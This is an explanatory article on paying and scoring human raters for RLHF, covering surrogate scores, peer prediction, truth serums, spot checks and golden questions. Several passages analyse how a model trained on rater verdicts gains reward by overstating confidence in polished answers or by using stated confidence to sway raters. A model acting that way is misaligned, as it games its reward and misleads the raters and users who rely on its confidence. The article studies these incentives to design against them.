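If raters approve 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.20) and reject 5% of right ones (b = 0.05), an approval gives a surrogate score of (0.80S₁ − 0.05S₀)/0.75 and a rejection gives (0.95S₀ − 0.20S₁)/0.75. A right answer is approved 95% of the time and rejected 5% of the time, so its average score is exactly S₁, because the S₀ terms cancel. A wrong answer is approved 20% of the time and rejected 80% of the time, so its average score is exactly S₀. Mistaken verdicts still affect individual scores, but their effects cancel out in expectation.

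Under the Brier-based reward, a model that states 30% receives 0.55 for an approval and −0.25 for a rejection. If its true chance of being right is 30%, raters approve 42.5% of the time and the average reward is 0.09, the same as with a perfect answer key. Stating 42.5% now lowers the average to 0.074, so the model again does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The correction makes rewards noisier. According to Liu, Wang and Chen, the variance of the score contains the factor 1/(1 − a − b)². That factor is 1.8 for the careful raters and 11 for those who approve 65% of wrong answers, so a developer with poor raters would need many more verdicts to get an equally clear signal. If a and b add up to 1, raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the truth from their verdicts.

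A more serious limitation is that the correction works only if, among right answers and among wrong answers, raters' mistakes are unrelated to what the model knows. Language models may well violate this condition. Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are polished and raters approve 65% of them, while the rest are plain and raters approve 5%. Raters still approve 20% of wrong answers on average, so the correction looks right. But a model that knows its answer is polished, and has a 30% chance of being right, expects approval 74% of the time. After the correction, it scores best by reporting 72% confidence. For a plain answer with the same 30% chance, it scores best by reporting 16%. The formula corrects for the average error rate but still gives the model a strong incentive to be overconfident about its most persuasive answers. Using separate error rates for polished and plain answers would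 solve this example, but a developer would first have to know which features persuade raters.

Developers also have to learn the error rates. They could compare some verdicts with trusted answers, or they could follow Liu, Wang and Chen, who estimate the rates from many people's reports on many similar questions, a form of peer prediction. In their tests on 14 datasets of human forecasts, this method's scores reflected the forecasters' true accuracy better than those of other methods that work without answers. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that asked people to forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Many of the questions would never have an answer, so the project used surrogate scores, whose average approaches the average Brier score as the number of forecasts grows. However, a model trained on raters' verdicts might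 try to persuade the raters, whereas these forecasters were not trying to persuade whoever supplied the outcome.

Correction may be unnecessary if raters state probabilities rather than verdicts. The Brier-based reward equals 2yc − c², where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a developer replaces y with a rater's probability, the model's expected reward stays the same as long as that probability is right on average, given what the model knows. Liu, Wang and Chen cite earlier work by Witkowski and colleagues showing that this holds for unbiased substitutes in general. A developer could use one scoring rule to get honest probabilities from raters and another to score the model against those probabilities. But honest raters can still make predictable errors, and a model could exploit these just as it could exploit errors in verdicts.

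### When stated confidence sways the rater

Scoring rules also assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption holds when an answer key decides the score, because a model cannot make an answer true by sounding sure of it, but it may fail when a rater reads the stated confidence before judging the answer. Crowdworkers in an experiment by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors in assertive texts, so a confident claim could increase the chance of the approval it predicts.

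Suppose a rater who sees only the answer approves it with probability p, which is also the true chance that the answer is right. If the rater also sees the stated confidence c, the chance of approval moves a fifth of the way from p to c, to 0.8p + 0.2c. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula for the confidence report that earns the best expected Brier score when it is scored against the rater's approval. At p = 0.7, the best report is about 77%, which is higher than both the 70% chance that the answer is right and the resulting approval rate of about 71%. At p = 0.3, the best report is about 23%.

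A model can raise its average score by exaggerating either its confidence or its doubt, because the Brier rule gives higher average scores when outcomes are more predictable, and an exaggerated report makes the rater's verdict more predictable. If the chance of approval moved two-fifths of the way from the model's true chance of being right toward its stated confidence, a model with a 70% chance of being right would score best by claiming certainty, although the rater would approve only 82% of the time.

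Adding a point for right answers discourages deliberate wrong answers, but it also rewards overconfidence at every level, because the model now has more to gain from impressing the rater. With a pull of one-fifth, the model's expected reward is 1.6pc − 0.6c², which is highest when c is a third larger than p. A model with a 30% chance of being right maximizes its reward by claiming 40%, and one with a 60% chance by claiming 80%. From 75% upward, the model does best by claiming certainty.

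Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can fail in this way. Under fairly broad assumptions, the report with the highest expected score almost never matches the resulting probability, except possibly at the extremes. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. But for the Brier rule and a yes-or-no outcome, the gap can be at most half the strength of the pull, or 10 percentage points when the pull is one-fifth.

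An accurate forecast can still cause harm. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. The Brier rule gives an expected score of −0.09 for 10% or 90%, and −0.24 for 60%. It therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which keeps the bank safe, to the 90% forecast, which probably ruins it.

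Special scoring rules can make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no outcomes, but Oesterheld and colleagues consider them impractical. The stakes would vary so much that an expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as "right", "wrong" and "can't tell", no proper rule can make the error as small as desired. Chan suggests paying a flat fee and fining anyone whom an audit catches misreporting. This might work for people, but Chan doesn't see how to fine an algorithm, and the auditor would need some idea of the true probability.

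Another option is to treat the rater's behavior as fixed while adjusting the model's report, then measure the rater's behavior again and repeat. In the example with p at 0.7 and a pull of one-fifth, a model that starts by claiming certainty gets approval 76% of the time. If it then states 76%, approval falls to about 71%, and further rounds bring both the stated confidence and the approval rate to 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to honest reports under suitable conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead reinforces whichever reports earned more, including those that earned more by swaying the rater.

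The simplest precaution is to remove the stated confidence before a rater sees the answer. This is easy if the confidence is a number at the end, but much harder if it is part of the answer's wording, which is how people usually express doubt.

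## The case for peer prediction and truth serums

Scoring rules work best with an answer key, but nobody has one for many of the things raters judge, such as whether a summary leaves out something important, whether medical advice is cautious enough, or which of two explanations is clearer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes related cases, where the facts stay private, come out too late to base pay on, or depend on the report itself. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can make their own negative rating come true.

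Supporters of peer prediction point out that honest reports tend to agree, even when nobody can check them, because the raters are responding to the same answer. Two raters who read an evasive answer are both likely to find it evasive. A rater who doesn't read it can match the other only by luck or by guessing what people usually say. Agreement beyond that level is therefore a sign that both raters read the answer and reported what they saw. A developer can pay raters for this extra agreement without knowing any right answers.

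### Why agreement alone is a bad reward

The simplest rule pays raters whenever their reports match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this principle, in which two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label. Players score the most by guessing what most people will say, so the game can collect at most common knowledge. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the exact species, but doubts that the other player will, does better to type "lynx".

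When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, a rater who notices an invented fact in a polished answer loses money by rejecting the answer if most raters miss the error. Paying for agreement would discourage the reports that a developer most needs.

Economists and computer scientists have designed better rules, but their theorems differ in strength. Some show only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can earn more by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Raters might still earn more in an uninformative equilibrium, where reports don't depend on what the raters know, such as when everyone gives the same answer without reading anything. Other theorems rule this out by showing that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium. The strongest guarantee would be that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays best whatever the other raters do.

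### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser founded the field with a rule that converts each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report, then scores the forecast. Their example is about product reviews, but its numbers work equally well for a chatbot's answers. Suppose half of all answers are good, and that a good answer makes a good impression on 85% of raters and a poor answer on 45%.

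A rater who gets a bad impression can infer that the answer is probably poor. But even poor answers impress many people, so the next rater still has a 54% chance of getting a good impression. That chance is 71% if the first rater's impression is good. If the rule paid raters for matching reports, a rater with a bad impression would earn more on average by saying "good".

Under the rule that Miller and colleagues propose, the organizer does the following:

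1. The organizer collects one report from each rater, "good" or "bad", and assigns each rater a peer.
2. The organizer translates "bad" into a forecast that the peer has a 54% chance of saying "good", and translates "good" into a forecast of 71%.
3. The organizer scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule.

If the peer is honest, a rater with a bad impression expects a score of −0.69 for saying "bad" and −0.75 for saying "good". Saying "bad" scores better because it produces the forecast that matches the rater's true belief. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but has to trust the organizer to calculate correctly. Scaling up the payments puts more money at stake without weakening the incentive to be honest.

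The theorem holds for a single task and at least three raters who care only about their expected payment. The raters must share the same prior beliefs about how many answers are good and how raters form impressions of them, and the organizer must know those beliefs. A developer with a large archive of past ratings could estimate these beliefs, as Miller and colleagues suggest for online reviews. Raters can also report one after another, with each scored against the next, but the last rater has no successor. If that rater has no reason to be honest, neither does the one before, and so on back to the first. The organizer can avoid this by hiding the last three reports until all are in and scoring them against one another in a ring.

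The theorem guarantees that honesty is a strict equilibrium, so a rater who departs from it alone loses money. It doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium, and in this example it isn't. If all raters say "good" about everything, each scores −0.34, the logarithm of 0.71, while honest raters average −0.63. No rater gains by leaving the agreement, because saying "bad" when every peer says "good" scores −0.62.

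Changing the scores would not solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two raters, one task and two possible answers. If the raters report only their answers, every incentive-compatible rule has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Experimenters disagree about how often real people end up in such equilibria, but a designer who wants to exclude them needs more information from the raters. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the designer can get it by asking raters what they expect others to say or by giving them several similar tasks, and neither method requires knowing the raters' prior beliefs.

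### Asking raters what others will say

The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioral economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, takes the first route. Each participant answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

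The average in the first formula is a geometric mean. The information score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose members of a large group judge whether a chatbot's answer is misleading and predict how the others will judge it. On average, they predict that 25% will call it misleading, but 40% do. Those 40% each earn ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The other 60% call the answer fair, against an average prediction of 75%, so they each earn ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority earns more because its opinion was more common than predicted.

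The prediction score is a version of the logarithmic rule. A participant who predicted exactly 40% for "misleading" gets 0, the maximum. One who predicted 25% gets −0.05, and one who predicted 10% gets −0.31.

Surprising popularity rewards honesty because a sensible person treats their own impression as evidence about other people's. In the example from Miller and colleagues, raters with a bad impression expect 46% of others to share it, while raters with a good impression expect only 29% of others to have a bad one. A rater with a bad impression therefore thinks the group as a whole will probably underestimate how common that impression is. If a very large and otherwise honest group used Prelec's rule here, that rater would expect an information score of 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". A rater with a good impression would expect 0.04 for "good" and −0.34 for "bad". Honesty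 has the higher expected score in both cases, and the organizer doesn't need to know the 85%, the 45% or the share of good answers.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected information score. If the information and prediction scores count equally, the whole group's scores always add up to zero, so raters can't raise their total by all giving the same answer or by being honest. If the prediction score counts for less, an honest group's total is above zero on average.

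The theorem requires only one question, but participants must still share a common prior, though the organizer need not know it. The group must also be large enough that no single report noticeably shifts the averages. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh object that such large groups are unrealistic for paid crowd work, where every additional report on a task costs money. A developer would rarely want to pay hundreds of people to judge one answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that forms asking for predictions are cumbersome and that people reason badly about probabilities.

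In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a robust Bayesian truth serum that works with as few as three people and two possible answers. It takes one person's prediction, shifts it up or down according to a second person's answer, and scores the result against a third person's answer. Payments never fall below zero. Working with a smaller group weakens the guarantee. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that honesty is an equilibrium, but that raters who all give the same answer get the highest possible reward.

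### Subtracting agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid asking raters for predictions by using several tasks. Suppose two raters each judge a batch of answers, marking each answer correct or incorrect, with at least one answer in both batches. The rule gives each rater 1 point if they agree about a shared answer, and subtracts 1 point if the first rater's verdict on a second answer matches the other rater's verdict on a third. Because the two verdicts in the penalty concern different answers, how often they match depends only on the raters' general habits.

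The table shows average payments if half the answers are correct.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement across different answers | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and right 85% of the time | 74.5% | 50% | 0.245 |
| Both are honest, one right 85% and the other 70% of the time | 64% | 50% | 0.14 |
| Both always say "correct" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "correct" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
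| One is honest, the other reverses every verdict (both right 85%) | 25.5% | 50% | −0.245 |

The 74.5% is the chance that both raters are right (0.85 × 0.85) plus the chance that both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15). Raters who always say "correct" agree on the shared answer but also on everything else, so the penalty cancels the bonus. Raters who toss a coin also earn nothing, even if the coin is weighted to match the true share of correct answers. More skilled raters earn more, so the rule also gives raters a reason to look carefully.

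Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. The only plausible alternative is for everyone to reverse every verdict, which would take coordination and pay exactly the same. The proof requires that raters are right more than half the time when they try, and that the tasks look alike before raters start them. If a rater could see in advance which answers were hard to judge, they might earn more by working only on the easy ones. Raters also must not know who their peer is or which answers count for the bonus. The organizer doesn't need to know how skilled the raters are or how many answers are correct, and the rule works with two raters and three tasks.

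The incentive shrinks as verdicts become more predictable. If 90% of the answers are correct, two honest raters who are each right 85% of the time score only 0.09 on average, because their verdicts on two different answers now match 66% of the time. A developer whose model is usually right would have to pay more per point to compensate.

Rating forms with more than two options raise a subtler problem. Shnayder and colleagues prove that the rule keeps its guarantee if the options are categorical, meaning that when a rater chooses one option, a peer is less likely than usual to choose each of the others. "Does this animal swim, fly or walk?" probably meets that condition. Grades from 1 to 5 don't, because a rater who gives a 1 has reason to expect more 2s from others. They also examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition held for about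 a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

This matters for honest doubt, because "unsure" is a natural third option. Suppose the raters' true impressions of the same answer are distributed as follows:

| First rater's impression | Second rater: right | Second rater: unsure | Second rater: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 6% | 4% |
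| Unsure | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Wrong | 4% | 7% | 19% |

Honest raters agree 66% of the time on the same answer and 38% across different answers, so they score 0.28. If both say "wrong" whenever they are unsure, they agree 80% of the time on the same answer and 50% across different answers, so they score 0.30. Both strategies are equilibria, but hiding doubt scores higher because when one rater is unsure, the other is slightly more likely than usual to say "wrong".

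To deal with such cases, Shnayder and colleagues propose the correlated agreement rule, which treats two reports as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In the example, "unsure" and "wrong" would count as a match, and honest raters would also earn 0.30. The theorem guarantees that no strategy earns more than honesty, and that honesty earns strictly more than any strategy that ignores what the rater saw. The organizer has to know which options go together or estimate this from many tasks, and with an estimate the guarantee is approximate.

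But other strategies may pay as well as honesty. In the example, a rater who is unsure can expect the same payment for "unsure" as for "wrong", so the rule no longer rewards hiding doubt, but it doesn't reward admitting it either. Shnayder and colleagues show that no rule of a similar form, with the same information, makes honesty pay more than every other strategy in a wider range of cases. A developer who wants raters to report doubt should therefore first check whether, in past ratings, one rater's "unsure" makes both "right" and "wrong" less likely than usual from another. If so, the original rule rewards honest reports of doubt.

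### Paying for comparisons

RLHF mostly relies on pairwise preference ratings, which don't fit the multi-task rules. Those rules assume that one task provides no information about another, but preferences are usually transitive, so some comparisons help predict others. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this overlap into a payment. Three raters each compare one pair out of three answers, A, B and C. Suppose the first rater says that A beats B. That makes it likelier that A is strong and B is weak, so the rater should expect others to prefer C to B, and A to C. The payment depends on what the other two raters say:

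| Rater comparing B and C | Rater comparing A and C | Payment for saying "A beats B" | Payment for saying "B beats A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats B | A beats C | 2 | −2 |
| C beats B | C beats A | 0 | 0 |
| B beats C | A beats C | 0 | 0 |
| B beats C | C beats A | −2 | 2 |

In the last row, saying "A beats B" would complete a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the first row, saying "B beats A" would also complete a circle. The rule penalizes a rater for doing this. If all orders of the three answers are equally likely and each rater picks the better of two answers 85% of the time, then on average an honest report earns 0.33, a false one loses 0.33, and a random one earns nothing.

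Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium. Among symmetric equilibria, in which all raters use the same strategy, only the one where everyone reverses their choices pays as much. An asymmetric equilibrium might pay more, but the raters would need complex coordination to reach it. The rule requires at least three items and three raters, and each rater can judge just one pair. The organizer doesn't have to know anyone's beliefs. The theorem covers several standard models of preference, including the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer who trusts that formula to train a reward model has already accepted much of what the payment rule assumes.

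Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have received positive payments for their actual preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone's choices had been random. The researchers picked people of similar age and background because the theorem assumes that raters have similar tastes. If tastes are polarized, a rater whose payment depends on two people from the opposite camp may earn more by misreporting. The researchers consider the assumption reasonable for judging the quality of language models' outputs, but less reasonable for political opinions.

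Raters can also rank several answers at once. To score these rankings, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to simply rewarding agreement in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Each pair of answers that two raters put in the same order adds a point, and each pair they put in opposite orders subtracts one. Four answers form six pairs, so identical rankings earn 6 points, rankings that differ on one pair earn 4, and opposite rankings earn −6.

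Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other fails when they label answers "good" or "bad", because a rater may know in advance that most people will say "good". Rankings avoid this if the answers are interchangeable beforehand, so that nobody has reason to expect A to beat B before reading them. A peer is then more likely than not to perceive the same order as the rater. This holds even if raters differ in accuracy and know more about the answers than a ranking can express.

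Two raters who rank the same items are enough. If the other raters are honest, an honest report is at least as likely as a false one to reach any given payment, and more likely to reach some. Under the earlier rules, honesty maximizes only the average payment, which may not be what a rater cares about. A rater who dislikes risk, or who needs a minimum score to be hired again, would still prefer to be honest under this rule. In simulations and on the sushi data, its payments also tracked the quality of a rater's report more closely than payments under the other rules Chen and colleagues tried.

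On its own, that result doesn't make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. Raters who always rank the answers in the order shown would agree perfectly. The suggested remedy is to shuffle and rephrase the answers for each rater, so that the order varies between raters. Honesty then earns the highest reward, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings. Shuffling doesn't hide features such as length, though, so raters could still agree to put the longest answer first.

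The assumption of interchangeable items also causes a problem when training a model to abstain, because a rater can recognize "I don't know" at a glance and may know how others usually treat it. Suppose raters prefer a guess to an abstention in 70% of comparisons, and when one rater prefers the abstention, a peer agrees 47% of the time. Paying for agreement then gives that rater an incentive to choose the guess, which the peer prefers 53% of the time.

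Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can avoid this problem if the developer treats comparisons between a guess and an abstention as a separate set of similar tasks. Peers prefer the abstention only 30% of the time overall, so 47% is unusually high. After the penalty, honestly choosing the abstention adds 0.17 to the rater's expected payment, while choosing the guess subtracts 0.17. A rater who values an admission of ignorance therefore expects to earn more by saying so, even in the minority. But the other raters would report their preferences honestly too, so if most of them prefer a guess, the ratings would accurately reflect that preference and the reward model would learn it.

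### Honesty pays if others are honest

The table compares the designs. In every case, the raters must care only about their payments.

| Design | Smallest setup | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecast of a peer's report | 3 raters, 1 task | Shared prior, known to the organizer | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Bayesian truth serum | Very many raters, 1 task | Shared prior, which the organizer need not know | Honesty is an equilibrium with the highest information score |
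| Robust Bayesian truth serum | 3 raters, 1 task | Shared prior, which the organizer need not know | Honesty is an equilibrium, but identical answers may pay more |
| Multi-task agreement, two options | 2 raters, 3 tasks | Tasks look alike; raters beat chance | Honesty is the best-paying equilibrium |
| Correlated agreement | 2 raters, 3 tasks | Tasks look alike; organizer knows which options go together | No strategy pays more than honesty, but some may tie |
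| Payment for pairwise comparisons | 3 raters, 3 items | Transitive preferences; similar raters | Honesty is the best-paying symmetric equilibrium |
| Ordinal agreement | 2 raters ranking the same items | Items are interchangeable beforehand | Honesty is an equilibrium even for raters who dislike risk, and the best-paying one after shuffling |

None of these designs makes honesty a dominant strategy, because a rater's best report always depends on what the peers do. Under the multi-task rule, an honest rater whose peer reverses every verdict loses 0.245 on average, and would gain 0.245 by reversing too. Lehmann notes that honesty can be dominant when the organizer compares reports with a known outcome, and so advises against peer prediction wherever the truth is available.

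A few reliable raters can partly offset this weakness. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that answering without looking is no longer an equilibrium if there is any chance that a rater's peer is a trusted person who always reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The organizer doesn't need to know who the trusted people are.

However, the incentive may be tiny. Suppose half the answers are correct, 5% of peers are trusted and everyone else always says "correct". A rater who starts judging honestly, and is as accurate as the trusted peers at 85%, earns an average of 0.245 points when compared with a trusted peer. That happens one time in 20, so the rater earns about 0.012 points per answer overall. If judging an answer takes 10 cents' worth of effort, each point must be worth more than $8 to make honesty worthwhile. Once all the raters were honest, the developer would be paying each of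 them about $2 per answer.

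## The case for checking a few answers and paying on them

Developers could also use a few trusted people more directly than peer prediction does, by having them determine the right answers to a small share of the questions and paying every rater for their results on that share. Supporters of spot checks argue that this keeps the main strength of scoring rules, which is that honesty pays best whatever the other raters do. Checking a small share also costs far less than producing a full answer key.

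### Why a rare check can be enough

A developer could score each report with probability q and pay a flat fee the rest of the time. If a rater believes that an answer has a probability p of being right and states c, the expected payment under the Brier rule is

q × [−(c − p)² − p(1 − p)] + an amount that doesn't depend on c

This is highest at c = p for any q above zero. The same holds for every strictly proper rule, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change which report scores best. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Honest forecasts pay best as long as each of the ten studies has some chance of being the one repeated.

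Raters don't have to know q, but q must not depend on what they report. If the developer checked only confident reports and paid the full amount for the rest, raters could avoid every check by claiming to be unsure.

The incentive shrinks along with q. Under the $9 Brier payment described earlier, a rater who is 60% sure loses an average of $1.44 by claiming certainty. If the developer checks only 5% of reports, the average loss is about 7 cents. Raising the stake to $180 per checked report would restore the incentive for the same average cost as checking every report at $9, but raters' income would then depend on a few large payments.

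### Double or nothing

Many people find it hard to put a number on their confidence. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, ask for less: online workers either answer a question or mark "I'm not sure". The organizer hides a few check questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, and calculates a bonus from the check questions alone:

1. The bonus starts at a small amount.
2. Each right answer multiplies it by 1/T, where T is the confidence threshold that the organizer wants.
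3. Each skipped question leaves it unchanged.
4. A single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

If the bonus is currently B, answering a check question with probability p of being right gives an average bonus of p × B/T, while skipping it leaves the bonus at B. Answering is better exactly when p is above T. The other questions don't affect this comparison, because the average final bonus is the starting amount multiplied by p/T for each check question the worker answers. Workers don't know which questions are checks, but the same strategy is best whichever ones are chosen. The proof assumes that a worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent.

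With three check questions and T at 0.5, the bonus could start at 10 cents and double with each right answer, up to 80 cents. The table shows the options for a worker who is 90% sure of one answer, 60% sure of another and 30% sure of the third.

| Questions answered | Chance that all are right | Bonus if all are right | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| The 90% one | 90% | 20 cents | 18 cents |
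| The 90% and 60% ones | 54% | 40 cents | 21.6 cents |
| All three | 16.2% | 80 cents | 13 cents |

The worker does best by skipping only the question they are less than 50% confident about. With only two options, a worker is always at least 50% confident in their best guess, so a developer using this rule for pairwise preference ratings would need a higher T.

Other rules set the same threshold. For example, the organizer could split the 80 cents equally among the check questions, then pay the full share for a right answer, a fraction T of it for a skip and nothing for an error. This additive rule resembles the partial credit for abstaining that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models. Shah and Zhou prefer multiplication because it meets a condition they call "no free lunch," which requires that a worker who gets every attempted check question wrong receive only the minimum payment.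 They prove that no other incentive-compatible rule meets it.

The proof rests on workers whose confidence is exactly T. They must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so for each check question

T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong = pay if skipped

With two check questions and a minimum payment of zero, a worker who gets the first one wrong and skips the second must receive nothing. The equation sets that payment equal to the weighted average of what they would get for a right and a wrong second answer, so the average is also zero. Payments can't be negative, so both must be zero, and a right answer can never make up for a wrong one. Since any error makes the payment zero, the equation allows only one payment for a right answer, the payment for a skip divided by T.

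The condition sounds mild but leads to a harsh rule. However, the rule wastes little money on people who don't read the questions. With three two-option check questions and a maximum payment of 80 cents, random guessing earns an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplicative one. Shah and Zhou prove that no other incentive-compatible rule with the same maximum and minimum payments pays random guessers so little.

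Shah and Zhou prove that no incentive-compatible rule can pay only the minimum to a worker who skips every question, because a worker who was unsure of every answer would then have nothing to lose by guessing. An organizer who wants workers to admit doubt must therefore pay more than the minimum even to those who answer nothing.

### The experiments on Mechanical Turk

In 2013 Shah and Zhou posted nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers looked for the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, identified dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of government, and transcribed license plates, blurry text and speech. For each task, one group of 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed sum for each right answer to a check question. A second group of 35 could skip questions and was paid under the multiplicative rule. A third group could also say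 how sure they were. Workers completed the nine tasks a total of 945 times, each time for a few cents of base pay and a bonus that depended on their answers to two to eight check questions.

In the bridge task, the third group's bonus grew by 50% for a right answer marked "absolutely sure" and fell to zero for a wrong one. For "moderately sure", it grew by 40% for a right answer and halved for a wrong one. Under these payments, "moderately sure" pays more on average than skipping when confidence is above about 56%, and "absolutely sure" is the best choice above about 83%.

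Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower in most tasks. Answers marked with higher confidence were also right more often. Because skipping leaves fewer answers, Shah and Zhou also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases, the majority-vote answers had a lower error rate when workers could skip, and in many the rate was lower by half or more.

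It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the payment rule. The first group had no "I'm not sure" option, and offering that option for a flat fee might have worked just as well. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and did not expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to affect the results much, because workers encountered the rule only briefly. They think incentive compatibility matters more in the long run, once people start looking for ways to game a platform's payments.

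For RLHF, the most useful effect would be that raters catch a larger share of the errors in the answers they rate, because they would skip answers they can't judge instead of guessing and approving some of the wrong ones. As that share rises, so does the confidence threshold that the ratings imply for the model. But the rule only gets raters to reveal doubts they already have, so a rater who finds a false answer convincing will still approve it with confidence.

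### Golden questions for preference raters

The Mechanical Turk tasks had definite answers, which preference questions often lack. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a contract that pays preference raters a base wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on hidden check questions. They argue that these "golden questions" need answers that careful people agree on, and should look like the other questions.

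To find such questions, they pick the pairs of answers for which a reward model predicts people's preference with the most confidence. Experts can then remove unsuitable pairs. The method seems to find clear cases. On most of six preference datasets, the model's most confident 10% of predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 raters from the research platform Prolific. Each rater chose the safer of two answers nine times, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both check questions right. For 45 raters, the check questions contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2", a common attention test in surveys. The other 45 saw the same two questions without the instruction.

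| Type of check question | Accuracy on the other seven questions, raters who passed | Raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Without an instruction | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

Golden questions that looked ordinary better separated careful raters from careless ones, although the difference is modest for groups of this size. Every rater could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers.

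Raters who can recognize golden questions can save their effort for those. A small pool makes this easier, because workers notice and flag repeated questions, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. The crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower never gave a worker the same check question twice, according to *SemStyle* (2018), an image-captioning project that used the platform. A developer could also pick some of a rater's finished judgments at random and have an expert review them. Raters can't recognize these checks while working, because the developer chooses them afterward, but the expert has to do new work for every rater, whereas many raters can answer the same golden question.

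Using only clear-cut golden questions gives raters a reason to be careful, but not to admit doubt about hard cases, where admitting it matters most. A rater who finds two answers hard to compare can infer that the pair is probably not a check, so their response probably won't affect their pay. Shah and Zhou's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the checks are a random sample of all the questions.

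The selection method could even discourage honest doubt. Reward models often score hedged answers too low, so one might predict with near certainty that a confident wrong answer is better than a hedged right one. Unless an expert removed that pair, raters who preferred the honest answer would lose their bonus.

### When careful people disagree

Preference datasets contain many close calls. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a large collection of preferences, found many extremely ambiguous pairs. In some, the user asked a vague question and both answers requested clarification in slightly different words. The project gave priority to objective, less controversial pairs.

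Paying raters to match an expert on close calls rewards them for sharing the expert's taste. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it screened them partly by their agreement with its own researchers, with 75% as a soft minimum. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats these raters as extending the designers' judgment. On that view, the designers' answers are an acceptable standard. But if the ratings are meant to show what the public prefers, the same checks would penalize honest disagreement.

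A partial remedy is to let raters dispute the official answers. CrowdFlower's workers could challenge a check question, and some did so successfully. *SemStyle* also revised or removed questions that workers consistently got "wrong".

Disagreement among careful people also makes checks less informative. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful people pick the more popular answer 90% of the time, a fully attentive rater agrees with an equally careful expert on 82% of pairs, and a rater who tosses a coin for a fifth of the pairs agrees on about 76%. A developer would need about 270 checks to tell these two raters apart with a 10% chance of error either way. If careful people split 60 to 40, the agreement rates are 52% and 51.6%, and the developer would need more than 100,000 checks.

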